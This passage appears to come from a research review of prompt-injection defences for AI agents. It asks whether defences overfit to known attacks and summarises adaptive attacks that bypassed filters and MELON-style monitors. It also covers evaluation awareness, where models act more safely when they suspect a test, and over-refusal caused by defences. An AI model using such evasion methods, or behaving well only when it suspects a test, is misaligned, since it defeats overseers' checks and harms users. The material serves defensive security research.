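*PIArena* found that an adaptive attack succeeded much more often than static ones against nearly all defences, and concluded that static tests give a false sense of security. The conclusion is sound, because an attacker can use the stronger attack whatever the reason for its success. But the higher success rate alone doesn't show overfitting. For example, a filter might stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, whether old or new. If a static attack works on the undefended agent 20% of the time and an adaptive one 60%, the filter will reduce these rates to 10% and 30%. The attack success rate (ASR) is three times as high for the adaptive attack, even though the filter is equally effective against both.

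To separate the two explanations, the tester can run the same search on the undefended agent and calculate how much protection the defence gives against each attack. For a set of attacks $X$,

$$P(X) = 1 - \frac{\text{ASR with the defence}}{\text{ASR without the defence}}$$

If $K$ is the set of known attacks and $N$ is the set of new ones, $P(K) - P(N)$ measures how much protection the defense loses on the new attacks. A clearly positive difference is evidence of overfitting, while a difference near zero suggests that the new attacks were only stronger.

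In one case from Ma and colleagues' AgentDyn results, the new attack's greater strength explains the whole rise in ASR. With GPT-4o-mini and Spotlighting, which marks where tool outputs begin and end, the ASR rose from 48.2% under the static attack to 55.7% under AutoDojo, their adaptive search. Without a defence, it rose from 51.1% to 59.1%. Spotlighting lowered the ASR by about 6% relative to no defence under both attacks, so it is a poor defence but no worse against the new attacks.

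PIGuard in AgentDojo is very different. On GPT-4o-mini, it let through 0.0% of static attacks and 28.0% of AutoDojo's. The undefended agent's rates were 58.6% and 52.4%, so AutoDojo was not the stronger attack in general. PIGuard's protection was

$$P(\text{static}) = 1 - \frac{0.0}{58.6} = 100\%, \qquad P(\text{AutoDojo}) = 1 - \frac{28.0}{52.4} \approx 47\%$$

The same calculation for all ten defences on GPT-4o-mini gives:

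| Defence | Protection, static | Protection, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 33% | 23% |
| Spotlighting | 12% | 11% |
| PromptGuard | 8% | 6% |
| PIGuard | 100% | 47% |
| ProtectAI | 88% | 71% |
| DataFilter | 78% | 36% |
| Progent | 86% | 85% |
| DRIFT | 96% | 88% |
| CaMeL | 100% | 100% |
| ROPE | 89% | 92% |

PIGuard and DataFilter lost far more protection than the other defenses. DRIFT's attack success rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4%, but it still stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Each comparison was run only once, so the small differences in the table may be noise.

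PIGuard's average also hides a large difference between environments. Its protection against AutoDojo was 75% in travel and 72% in Slack, but only 16% in banking, where 81 of the 109 successful attacks occurred.

The comparison is useful across models too. Under AutoDojo, PIGuard's protection was 87% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it reduced ASR from 34.7% to 4.6%, but only 41% on GPT-5.4-mini, where it reduced ASR from 8.7% to 5.1%. GPT-5.4-mini's ASR with the filter was low mostly because the model itself resisted most of the attacks.

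These figures show that PIGuard's protection is narrow. To call it overfitted, we would also need evidence that its developers used AgentDojo's template, or something very like it, when they built or chose the filter, and success rates can't provide that. We also can't tell from the figures how novel an attack must be to get past PIGuard, because AutoDojo's texts came from a new search method and often used a new strategy, such as imitating a billing notice. Testing a paraphrase of the stock template that still read as a command would show whether new wording alone is enough.

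### Weaknesses of the comparison

AutoDojo writes separate attacks for each target, so the 52.4% and the 28.0% come from different texts. The 47% reduction therefore isn't the share of a fixed set of attacks that PIGuard catches. An attacker who rewrites a text to get past a filter may make it less persuasive to the agent, and the 47% includes any such loss. A tester could separate these effects by also trying the texts written against PIGuard on the undefended agent, and the texts written against the undefended agent on PIGuard.

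The baseline is also a little low, because AutoDojo may not reuse the static attack, which works better than AutoDojo's own texts on the undefended agent. If we use the static attack's 58.6% as the baseline, PIGuard's protection against AutoDojo rises from 47% to 52%.

The choice of search method makes a bigger difference. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive methods the same number of trials as AutoDojo. Their best result was 23.1% on the undefended agent, 18.1% with PIGuard and 5.7% with DataFilter. By this measure, PIGuard's protection is 22%, less than half the figure from AutoDojo, while DataFilter's is 75%, about double the figure from AutoDojo. Some of the earlier methods may have needed more trials to work properly, but the reversed ranking shows that a single search method is not enough to rank defences.

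The calculation is unreliable when success rates are close to zero. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded in one of 389 cases with no defence and in 11 with the ProtectAI filter. The formula gives a protection of −1,000%, which is meaningless. Low rates also make it hard to tell strong defences from useless ones. Testers should therefore make the comparison on a model on which the attacks succeed fairly often.

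### Three imagined agents

Suppose that three airline agents all have an ASR of 0% on AgentDojo's stock attacks.

An agent that has memorised the attack texts and ignores any record containing them is overfitted. It fails as soon as the attacker rewords the message, which is the lowest level of novelty, even though the new message is no stronger than the old one.

Another agent refuses to use anything that comes from outside the conversation. New wording, strategies and search methods make no difference, because the agent never reads the attacker's text. It is not overfitted, but it also can't look up a reservation, so its clean utility is close to zero.

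The third agent reads outside data, but its software prevents that data from determining where money or certificates go, however the attacker words the message. This agent is not overfitted either, if its rules are right. CaMeL and ROPE come closest to this design.

Such a defence can miss some attacks without being overfitted. In AgentDojo's Slack environment, ROPE let through 15.2% of static attacks and 11.4% of AutoDojo's. It reduced attack success by 79% relative to the undefended agent in both cases, so whatever weakness remained applied equally to old and new attacks.

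A new environment is a harder test for these defences because someone has to write rules for it. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their AgentDyn tests for this reason. They cite earlier AgentDyn results in which CaMeL had an attack success rate of zero and a clean utility of zero with every model tested, the same scores as an agent that refuses everything.

### Problems that look like overfitting

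Test data can leak into a model's training data. If a model had seen the correct final database for each of τ-bench's airline tasks, its clean utility, which is measured without attacks, would rise. Leaked attacks can cause overfitting, but a model might also learn something general from them. A developer can also overfit a defence without any leak, by tuning it on public attacks.

A weak attack can produce the same pattern of scores as an overfitted defence. The static attack was too weak to test Spotlighting on Claude Haiku 4.5, since its ASR was only 0.3% even against the undefended model. With Spotlighting, the ASR rose from 0.0% under the static attack to 1.8% under AutoDojo. This resembles PIGuard's failure on a smaller scale, but the undefended model's ASR under AutoDojo was also 1.8%.

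Over-refusal lowers the ASR by stopping harmless work as well as attacks. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two harmless questions in one prompt and gave it to a Llama 3 model fine-tuned with StruQ, a method that teaches models to ignore instructions in data. The model refused 6% of general-knowledge questions placed first and 90% of those placed second, up from 0.5% and 4% before the fine-tuning. Over-refusal shows up as lower clean utility, while overfitting shows up as a higher ASR on new attacks than on known ones. The same shortcut could cause both, since a model that refuses whatever comes last may also follow an attack that comes earlier.

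Inaction is a milder form of the same problem. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default instructions, but in the transcripts it often put off payments when the user had left out details. The researchers therefore told the agent that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification.

A developer may also fix one known weakness and claim only to have done that. Suppose someone trains PIGuard to catch the billing notice that AutoDojo found. The retrained filter will probably do better on that notice than on new attacks, so its scores will resemble those of an overfitted filter. But if the developer claims only that the filter now catches this notice, it is right to test it on this notice. The result is misleading when someone presents it as evidence of general protection. Ma and colleagues think such repairs are worthwhile,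 but note that an attacker can run the search again on the repaired filter.

### When an agent recognises a test

An agent may also behave better because it has recognised that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found that on hazardous tasks, the models' written reasoning suggested they suspected a test in 19% of single-turn runs and 6% of runs in which the model acted in a loop. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of the runs with suspicion, acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of its other runs. Two other open models also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test.

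This is only a correlation, since a task with an obvious hazard may both look like a test and make a model more careful. Suspicion also doesn't always lead to caution. In one run, the model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be the correct answer, but still carried out the dangerous instruction.

*Trilemma* (2026) studied deception by agents acting for employees in a simulated workplace and found no clear effect of suspecting a test. Of 140 agents examined, 41 suspected a test, and they deceived others at about the same rate as the agents that did not. A sample of this size can rule out a large effect but not a modest one.

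Experiments that vary what a model is told can help identify the cause. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. The models may have become more careful because the prompt made the request seem serious, whether or not it mentioned a test.

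A model's behaviour also depends on what kind of test it thinks it is taking. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits. When they inserted such reasoning themselves, 10 of the 11 insertions changed compliance in the predicted direction. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look either more or less safe.

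None of these four experiments measured resistance to prompt injection, so they don't show how much test recognition affects an ASR. Comparing the agent with an undefended one wouldn't reveal the effect, because both run inside the same test. A model that is careful only in tests could resist known and new attacks equally well there and still be easy to attack in ordinary use. A tester can look for overfitting by changing the attack and keeping the environment the same, but looking for test recognition requires keeping the attack the same and removing signs that the environment is a test, such as invented company names or implausible dates.

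## Evidence that defences are tuned to the attacks they have seen

Researchers saw defences fail against new attacks long before anyone built agents on language models. In the 2010s they found that tiny changes to a photograph could make an image classifier mislabel it, and many published defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) then broke a series of these defences with attacks tailored to each one. Tseng and colleagues (2024) similarly found that programs trained to resist a known exploit in the board game Go still lost to newly trained attackers, which mostly used variants of that exploit.

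According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, training an image classifier on a fixed collection of altered images gave it little protection against new ones. Training helped only when developers searched for new alterations at every training step, and even then only against the kinds of alteration the search could produce. There is now fairly direct evidence that some defences for language models follow the same pattern.

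### Attacks on published defences

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on eight defences, using two small agents. One, based on Vicuna-7B, used tools by following written instructions. The other was based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained to use tools, and only six of the defences suited it. The 100 test cases came from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the attacker tries either to harm the user directly, for example through a payment, or to steal the user's data.

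The attackers had full access to the agent and the defence, including the models' weights. Most attacks used GCG, the gradient-based search, to find a string of tokens that made the agent more likely to call the attacker's tool. Zhan and colleagues adjusted the search to each defence. Against a detector, they searched for a string that also made the detector classify the text as harmless. Against a defence that paraphrases incoming text, they searched for one that would still work after paraphrasing. GCG's strings often look like gibberish, so against a filter for improbable text they switched to AutoDAN, which produces more readable strings.

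The adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half of cases against every defence. One detector flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

The new attacks were also much stronger than the old ones. With no defence, the original attack succeeded against the Llama agent only 9% of the time, so a rate above 50% with a defence in place must be due in large part to the search. Zhan and colleagues report undefended rates only for the original attack, so for most of the defences we can't tell how much of the increase comes from stronger attacks and how much from overfitting to the old ones.

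Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna on InjecAgent cases in which the original attack had failed. This cut the original attack's success rate (ASR) from 56% to 12%, a relative reduction of 79%. Under the adaptive attack, the ASR was above 50%. Even if the adaptive attack would have succeeded every time without the defence, the defence reduced its ASR by less than 50%. The relative reduction therefore fell by at least 29 percentage points, and the adaptive attack's greater strength can't explain that loss.

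In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, including two against jailbreaks. They had four kinds of attacker. A gradient-based attacker uses the model's internal calculations, as GCG does. A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that its operators train on the scores its attacks receive. A search attacker keeps a population of texts and has a language model rewrite the best ones. The fourth kind was people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the automated attack that they expected to work best:

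| Defence | How it works | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks out text by source in the prompt | Search | ASR above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the tool output | Search | ASR above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | ASR 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | ASR 100% |
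| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Reinforcement learning | Succeeded in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Search | ASR 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Search | ASR above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | Search | ASR 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret task | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
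| MELON | Reruns the agent with a different task and compares tool calls | Search | ASR 95% |

Nasr and colleagues kept each defence's original style of test and sometimes added others, so these rates can't be used to rank the defences. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

Nasr and colleagues tested the defences under conditions that favoured the attacker. They set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. When they attacked the filters, they gave the search the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict.

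The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the tool outputs, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of an injection. A search given no information about MELON reached an ASR of 76%, because it happened to find texts that worked only in the first run. When the search was given a full description of MELON, it quickly began producing texts that told the agent to behave differently if it was summarising, and the ASR rose to 95%.

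The human attackers produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON, though these counts are not success rates. On a selected set of scenarios, the human attackers succeeded in every scenario and the search succeeded in 69%. The human result pools all participants' attempts, so it doesn't show that one person would beat one search.

The contrast is clearest for MetaSecAlign. Its developers reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search reached 96%. Even if the search would have succeeded every time against the undefended model, MetaSecAlign reduced the search's ASR by only 4%. If the static attacks succeeded against the undefended model only 20% of the time, MetaSecAlign reduced their ASR by 90%.

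The prompting defences seem to have failed in a simpler way, since attackers apparently didn't need to find a gap specific to them. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked when these defences were in place and the kinds that worked when they weren't.

Other researchers have broken some of the training defences. Narisetty and colleagues cite an evaluation by Jia and colleagues in which an adaptive version of GCG succeeded almost every time against StruQ on one benchmark. Against SecAlign, MetaSecAlign's predecessor, the attack succeeded 88% of the time on that benchmark and 46% of the time on another.

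### Training on attacks from a search

If training on fixed attacks is too narrow, an obvious remedy is to train the model on attacks that an adaptive attacker has found. He et al. tried this before building RETA, the defence proposed in their paper on task alignment. Their experiment is the most direct test of overfitting in this literature because they controlled which attacks the model was trained on.

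They started with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and a training set of fixed attacks. They then added attacks from RLHammer, the reinforcement-learning method mentioned earlier:

1. The attacking model writes several candidate injections for the same situation.
2. The agent runs with each candidate in its data.
3. A candidate earns a reward of 1 if the agent completes both the attacker's goal and the user's task, and 0 otherwise.
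4. Training makes the candidates that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.
5. For each successful attack, the agent's run is rewritten into a safe one, which goes into the defender's training set.

After this training, the attack success rate (ASR) fell on the kinds of attack in the training set. He and colleagues also tested five families of fixed attack that they had left out of that set. On one of these, which takes its template from InjecAgent, the ASR rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Nearly all the generated attacks had converged on two templates, so the defender had learned to recognise little beyond those two.

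The rise in ASR may be due to chance. Each family had 420 test cases, so successful attacks rose from about 108 to 129. If we treat the cases as independent, a rough 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 11. The safer conclusion is that the training gave no visible protection against this family.

The average ASR over all five families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but two of those families use the same templates on which the generated attacks had converged, so they were hardly new to the defender. If training had stopped every attack in those two families, the ASR in the two remaining families besides InjecAgent would have to be about 34% to produce the reported average, compared with 36% before training. The average is therefore compatible with a defender that had learned almost nothing beyond the two templates.

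The training did help somewhat against a new adaptive attack. A genetic search modelled on Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded in 57.5% of 40 cases before the training and 40.0% after it. The training also reduced the model's clean utility from 61.9% to 49.5%.

### Why the generated attacks became alike

The attacks converged because RLHammer rewards only success. Suppose one approach already works 80% of the time, and the attacking model tries a different one that works 20% of the time. In a group that contains both, most attempts with the new approach score below the average. Training therefore makes that approach rarer before the model can get better at it. After many rounds, nearly all the attacks are variations on the first approach. Researchers call this mode collapse. Generating more attacks doesn't help, because they add no new strategies to the defender's training set.

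RETA's attacking model gets a second reward, for attacks that known strategies don't explain. If $E$ is the 1-to-5 rating described earlier, the diversity reward is

$$r_{\text{div}} = 1 - \frac{E-1}{4}$$

An attack that known strategies fully explain earns a novelty bonus of 0, and one they don't explain at all earns 1. Success still carries more weight than novelty, since original text that never works would be useless for training. Every 50 steps, the software relearns its list of 32 known strategies from an archive that includes successful attacks rated 1 or 2, so a new strategy eventually stops earning the bonus.

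He et al. tested this reward by running the attacking model with and without it for five phases of 50 steps each. After each phase, they trained a new defender on that phase's attacks and measured its ASR on ChatInject, a family of attacks excluded from training. They also scored how well a fixed list of strategies explained the attacks, from 0 to 1.

| | Explained, first phase | Explained, last phase | ChatInject ASR, first phase | ChatInject ASR, last phase |
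|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without diversity reward | 0.797 | 0.860 | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| With diversity reward | 0.777 | 0.659 | 50.0% | 20.0% |

The reward clearly made the attacks more varied, but the evidence that it made the defender safer is weaker. The last defender trained with the reward did only five percentage points better than the last one trained without it, and no better than the first one trained without it.

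A later comparison gives stronger support for training on attacks from a search, though it doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. When He and colleagues trained the defender by reinforcement learning on fixed attacks only, the attack success rate (ASR) was 26.0% on the five attack families left out of training and 50.0% under the genetic search. When they trained it on attacks from RETA's attacking model, the rates were 4.2% and 17.5%. These attacks differed from the fixed ones in several ways, including how many there were and how well they worked.

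A defence's robustness also depends on how the model is taught to respond to the attacks. He et al. repeated the experiment in which the attacks had collapsed onto two templates, but taught the model to reason about the user's task before acting. The model's average ASR on the five families was 4.2% instead of 19.6%, and the genetic search succeeded 27.5% of the time instead of 40.0%. Clean utility recovered from 49.5% to 54.6%.

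### Shortcuts that catch harmless text

Success rates can show that a defence fails on new attacks, but not which features trigger it. To find out, Li and colleagues tested defences on harmless prompts that share a superficial feature with common attacks. A defence that rejects these prompts must be reacting to the feature, because they contain no attack.

The first feature was position. Training attacks usually come after the legitimate request, so a model can learn to distrust whatever comes last. The 90% refusal rate for second questions, mentioned earlier, came from a Llama 3 model trained with StruQ. This result needs careful interpretation because the second question was in a field that StruQ teaches the model to treat as data, so ignoring it was partly the intended behaviour.

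The results for Mistral, another open model, avoid this problem because both questions were part of the same instruction:

| Defence on Mistral | First question refused | Second question refused | Second question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

These are general-knowledge questions. Li and colleagues counted any response without a recognisable answer as a refusal, so some refusals may be garbled or unfinished replies. They also gave Mistral 173 prompts with five questions each. The undefended model kept answering, while the version trained with StruQ answered far less often from the second question onwards.

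This tendency would be damaging in an agent, because tool outputs come after the user's request in its context. An agent that treats whatever comes last as untrustworthy may fail to use the data it has just looked up. However, Li and colleagues tested models on exam questions, so we can't infer from their rates how often an agent would make this mistake.

The second feature was vocabulary. Words such as "override" are common in attacks, but a traveller might also write a note asking the airline to override an earlier seat request. Li and colleagues used 113 harmless prompts that each contained three such words and measured how often five filters rejected them. They then removed the words and tried again:

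| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts rejected | Prompts with attack words rejected | Same prompts without the words rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns are better evidence of what these words did than the first two, because they compare the same prompts with and without the words. Li and colleagues emphasise the difference between the first two columns, which is 49 percentage points for LakeraGuard, but the ordinary prompts came from other collections and differed in more than these words. Removing the words reduced the rejection rate by 30 percentage points for ProtectAIv2 but only 11 for LakeraGuard, which must have been reacting mainly to something else in the prompts. Deepset's filter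 rejected nearly all the prompts either way.

The third feature was an unfamiliar topic. Training data for these defences consists largely of conflicting instructions and attempts to override them, so Li and colleagues expected the defended models to do badly on science and mathematics questions. Llama's average accuracy on three sets of exam questions was 31.6% without a defence, 12.8% with StruQ and 22.4% with SecAlign. This may not be separate evidence, though, because five of the six averages in the topic test, including those for Mistral, match the averages from the position test almost exactly. The drop may reflect the questions' position rather than their topic.

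The same dependence on surface features appears with real attacks. In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, the filter PromptGuard reduced the ASR to 0.2% or less for three of the five families of fixed attack. For the other two, the ASR fell only from 27.4% to 20.0% and from 41.9% to 31.2%. A developer who tested only the first three families would have thought the filter almost perfect at blocking attacks. Under those three attacks, however, the filter also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed, from 32–46% to 16–20%.

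### Training that held up better

Some training defences have done well against attacks they had not seen. The finished version of RETA, by He and colleagues, has the agent make two checks before each tool call. The agent identifies anything in the latest tool output meant to redirect it, and checks that the planned call follows from the user's request. An attacker who rewords an injection still can't change that request. Training rewards the agent for resisting the attack, completing the user's task and doing both checks properly.

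He et al. trained RETA on shopping, coding and everyday tasks from AgentDyn, then tested it against six adaptive attacks in AgentDojo's four workplace environments. Both the environments and the attacks were new to RETA. The average attack success rate against RETA was 2.9% on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, and no single attack exceeded 7.5%.

Since He and colleagues also ran the attacks without a defence, we can work out each defence's protection relative to the undefended agent. On Qwen3-4B, the five families of fixed attack had an average ASR of 33.3% with no defence, and the six adaptive attacks had an average of 32.1%. The two sets were therefore about equally strong:

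| Defence | Protection, fixed attacks | Protection, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 13% | 12% |
| Sandwiching | 49% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 69% | 13% |
| PIGuard | 90% | −5% |
| DataSentinel | 30% | 13% |
| MELON | 88% | 35% |
| MetaSecAlign | 89% | 61% |
| RETA | 91% | 91% |

PIGuard gave excellent protection against the fixed attacks but none against the adaptive ones. MELON and PromptGuard also lost more than half of their protection against the adaptive attacks. Spotlighting and Sandwiching lost none, so overfitting does not explain their weakness. RETA protected well against the fixed attacks and lost none of that protection against the adaptive ones.

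RETA's adaptive results are imprecise because they come from only 40 cases per model, compared with 420 for each fixed attack. An attack success rate of 7.5% is three successes in 40, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 20%.

The searches also seem to have been weak. He and colleagues chose the 40 cases because at least one simple fixed attack had already worked on them against the undefended model. Yet on undefended Qwen3-4B, the best search succeeded in only 57.5% of these cases, and RLHammer in 17.5%. An attacker who tried the fixed attacks one after another would have done better than any of the searches. Against MetaSecAlign, the genetic search reached an ASR of 25%, while Nasr and colleagues' search reached 96%. Other differences between the two tests may explain part of this gap, but these experiments do not show that RETA can withstand a search as effective as Nasr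 and colleagues'.

RETA lowered clean utility slightly overall, from 61.9% to 60.8% on Qwen3-4B and from 48.5% to 45.4% on Llama. The drop was larger in some environments. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, Qwen3-4B completed 65% without RETA and 45% with it, though there are only 20 such tasks. The extra reasoning also made runs longer. In the workspace environment, an average run used about 34,000 tokens instead of 18,000 and took 11.3 seconds instead of 4.4.

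He and colleagues found two patterns in the remaining failures. Sometimes the agent stated in its reasoning that an instruction was untrustworthy but carried it out anyway. In other runs it refused to use outside data that the user's task required. For example, an airline agent might recognise an injection in a record's remarks field and then also ignore the flight number in that record.

*LocalAlign* attributes overfitting to a different part of the training data, the attacker's goals. In one example, the model has to answer "true" or "false" to whether a weather forecast is good. MetaSecAlign's training includes an injected command to do arithmetic, whose answer is "98". A model can learn to reject such an answer just because it is unrelated to the task. LocalAlign instead trains on commands that lead to a plausible wrong answer, such as "false" when the right one is "true", and gives more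 weight to the examples closest to the right answer.

On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, LocalAlign reduced ASR from MetaSecAlign's 45.0% to 7.0% under simple attacks, and from 56.0% to 9.0% under adaptive versions. On five tests of general ability, its largest drop compared with MetaSecAlign was less than 2%. LocalAlign also did better than MetaSecAlign against GCG, which attacks with optimised strings. Its training didn't include such strings, because generating them would have taken more than 10,000 times as much compute. LocalAlign's developers produced these results themselves, as RETA's did.

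Google has used adversarial training on a much larger scale. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi et al., 2025) describes fine-tuning Gemini on attacks found by automated searches. Kurakin and colleagues later tested Gemini models, but their results don't show how much such training helps, because the models differ in many other ways.

### Restricting actions instead of recognising attacks

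A defence that never tries to recognise attacks can't be tuned to their wording. Narisetty and colleagues compare this approach to the way developers solved SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. The solution was parameterised queries rather than better filters for malicious text. A parameterised query fixes the structure of a command before inserting the user's text, so the database never treats that text as a command.

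Natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data in this way, so developers can apply the same fix only outside the model, using software that checks every tool call against a set of rules. Security engineers have called this kind of component a reference monitor since the 1970s. It has to check every action, resist tampering and be simple enough for people to verify.

Progent and CaMeL, two of the defences that did well against AutoDojo, both take this approach. Progent's developers reported that it reduced the ASR from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark. CaMeL's developers reported no successful injections of the kind it is designed to stop. Both sets of results, like MetaSecAlign's 2%, come from static attacks.

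The evidence from adaptive attacks is encouraging but limited. Narisetty and colleagues' handwritten attack did no better than the static one, and AutoDojo's search gained little or nothing against either defence on GPT-4o-mini. Neither test was as demanding as the one that broke MetaSecAlign. The attacker's task is also different here, because the text has to lead the agent to do something harmful that the rules allow, rather than just get past a detector.

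How many tasks an agent can still complete with CaMeL depends heavily on the model. With OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, as reported earlier, it cut the share of tasks completed without an attack by more than half. CaMeL also requires developers to rebuild the agent around it, whereas they can add Progent to an existing one.

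Comparing these defences fairly with trained models is difficult. He et al. left CaMeL out of their tests because a system that plans all its actions in advance will automatically ignore some injections, but in other tasks it can't use information it needs. Its score therefore depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the defence.

The rules can also have weaknesses unrelated to wording. An attacker can try to mislead the language model that writes Progent's rules, and Progent's developers tested such attacks. CaMeL's developers showed that information can leak through side channels, which are indirect signs such as the actions the agent takes.

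The most basic weakness is assuming that the user's messages are safe. If a customer pastes a stranger's email into the chat and asks the airline's agent to deal with it, the software will label the email as coming from the customer. A rule that blocks instructions from untrusted sources will then let the stranger's instructions through, even if the developers wrote the rule carefully.

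## Why repeated use of a test suite weakens it

A developer can overfit a defence without training anything, just by keeping the version that scores best. Suppose the airline's developer writes 20 versions of a security warning for the agent, runs each on AgentDojo's 629 attacked cases and keeps the one with the lowest attack success rate (ASR). Suppose also that the versions are equally good and would each let through 10% of a very large collection of similar attacks. On 629 cases, chance typically moves a score by about 1.2 percentage points, so the lowest of 20 scores will be about 7.8% on average. With 1,000 versions, it will be about 6%.

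The winning score is too low because the developer chose it for being low. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) discusses this effect, known as the winner's curse, in systems that try many prompts or programs and keep the best. It argues that researchers should evaluate the whole tuning and selection procedure on cases that were not used to make the selection.

### How far a score can mislead

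If the developer writes all the versions before seeing any scores, a standard result limits the damage. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state it for $k$ classifiers and $n$ independent test cases. For an agent, it means that

$$\Pr(\text{some measured ASR is wrong by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

For a single version, the limit is $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$, a result called Hoeffding's inequality. With $k$ versions there are $k$ chances of a bad error, so the limit is at most $k$ times as large. Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin of error:

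$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With $n = 629$ cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 5.4 percentage points for one version, 9.2 for a thousand and 11.8 for a million. The margin grows slowly with the number of versions, $k$, because $k$ is inside a logarithm. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

Developers usually look at a score, change the defence and test again, so each version depends on earlier scores rather than being fixed in advance. Suppose the developer learns only whether each version beat the previous best. There are two possible second versions, four possible third versions and so on. Over ten tests, that makes 1,023 possible versions, and the formula has to cover all of them. Ten versions chosen this way therefore have the same 9.2-point margin as about a thousand fixed in advance.

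The number of possible versions is about $2^k$, and its logarithm is proportional to $k$, so the margin grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. For 100 versions, the margin is 24 points, compared with 8 if the developer had chosen them all beforehand.

Blum and Hardt show that a developer can inflate a score this much. For example, suppose a test requires a filter to label 629 texts as attacks or harmless. The developer could submit 100 lists of random labels, keep the lists that score above 50%, and take a majority vote of those lists for each text. By a rough calculation, the result would score about 59% on this test, although it has learned nothing about attacks.

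Honest work can have the same effect. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 measurements and a random label. The analyst keeps the measurements that seem to predict the label in both sets, and combines the best 500 into a classifier. Because the labels are random, no classifier can be expected to be right more than half the time on new examples. This one scored over 63% on the held-out examples because the analyst had already used them to choose the measurements.

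### Cases that share tasks

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. AgentDojo's 629 cases combine 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals, so an agent that refuses to send money to strangers will pass many cases at once.

If every case with the same user task had the same outcome, the suite would be equivalent to at most 97 independent cases, and the margin for one version would be at least 14 points. If the attacker's goal alone decided the outcome, the suite would be equivalent to at most 27 cases, with a margin of at least 26 points. The actual margin lies somewhere between these extremes and the margin for fully independent cases. Running the same cases again reduces the randomness from the model but doesn't add new tasks or goals.

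*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) describes a similar problem in a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The test had about 4,000 cases, but all were brain recordings from seven people. Scores on the two parts of the test differed substantially.

Companies may test an agent hundreds of times. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) examined 574 past runs of a benchmark for a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The paper's figures imply that the benchmark has about 520 questions. If each run tested a different version of the agent and all were fixed in advance, the margin of error would be about 10 points. If each version depended on earlier scores, $\sqrt{k/n}$, with $k$ versions and $n$ questions, would be about 1, so the theory would guarantee nothing. The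 study aimed to make testing cheaper and did not measure overfitting, so the actual error may have been small.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to tell developers less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, keeps the test answers hidden and publishes only clear improvements. Applied to an agent's ASR, it works like this:

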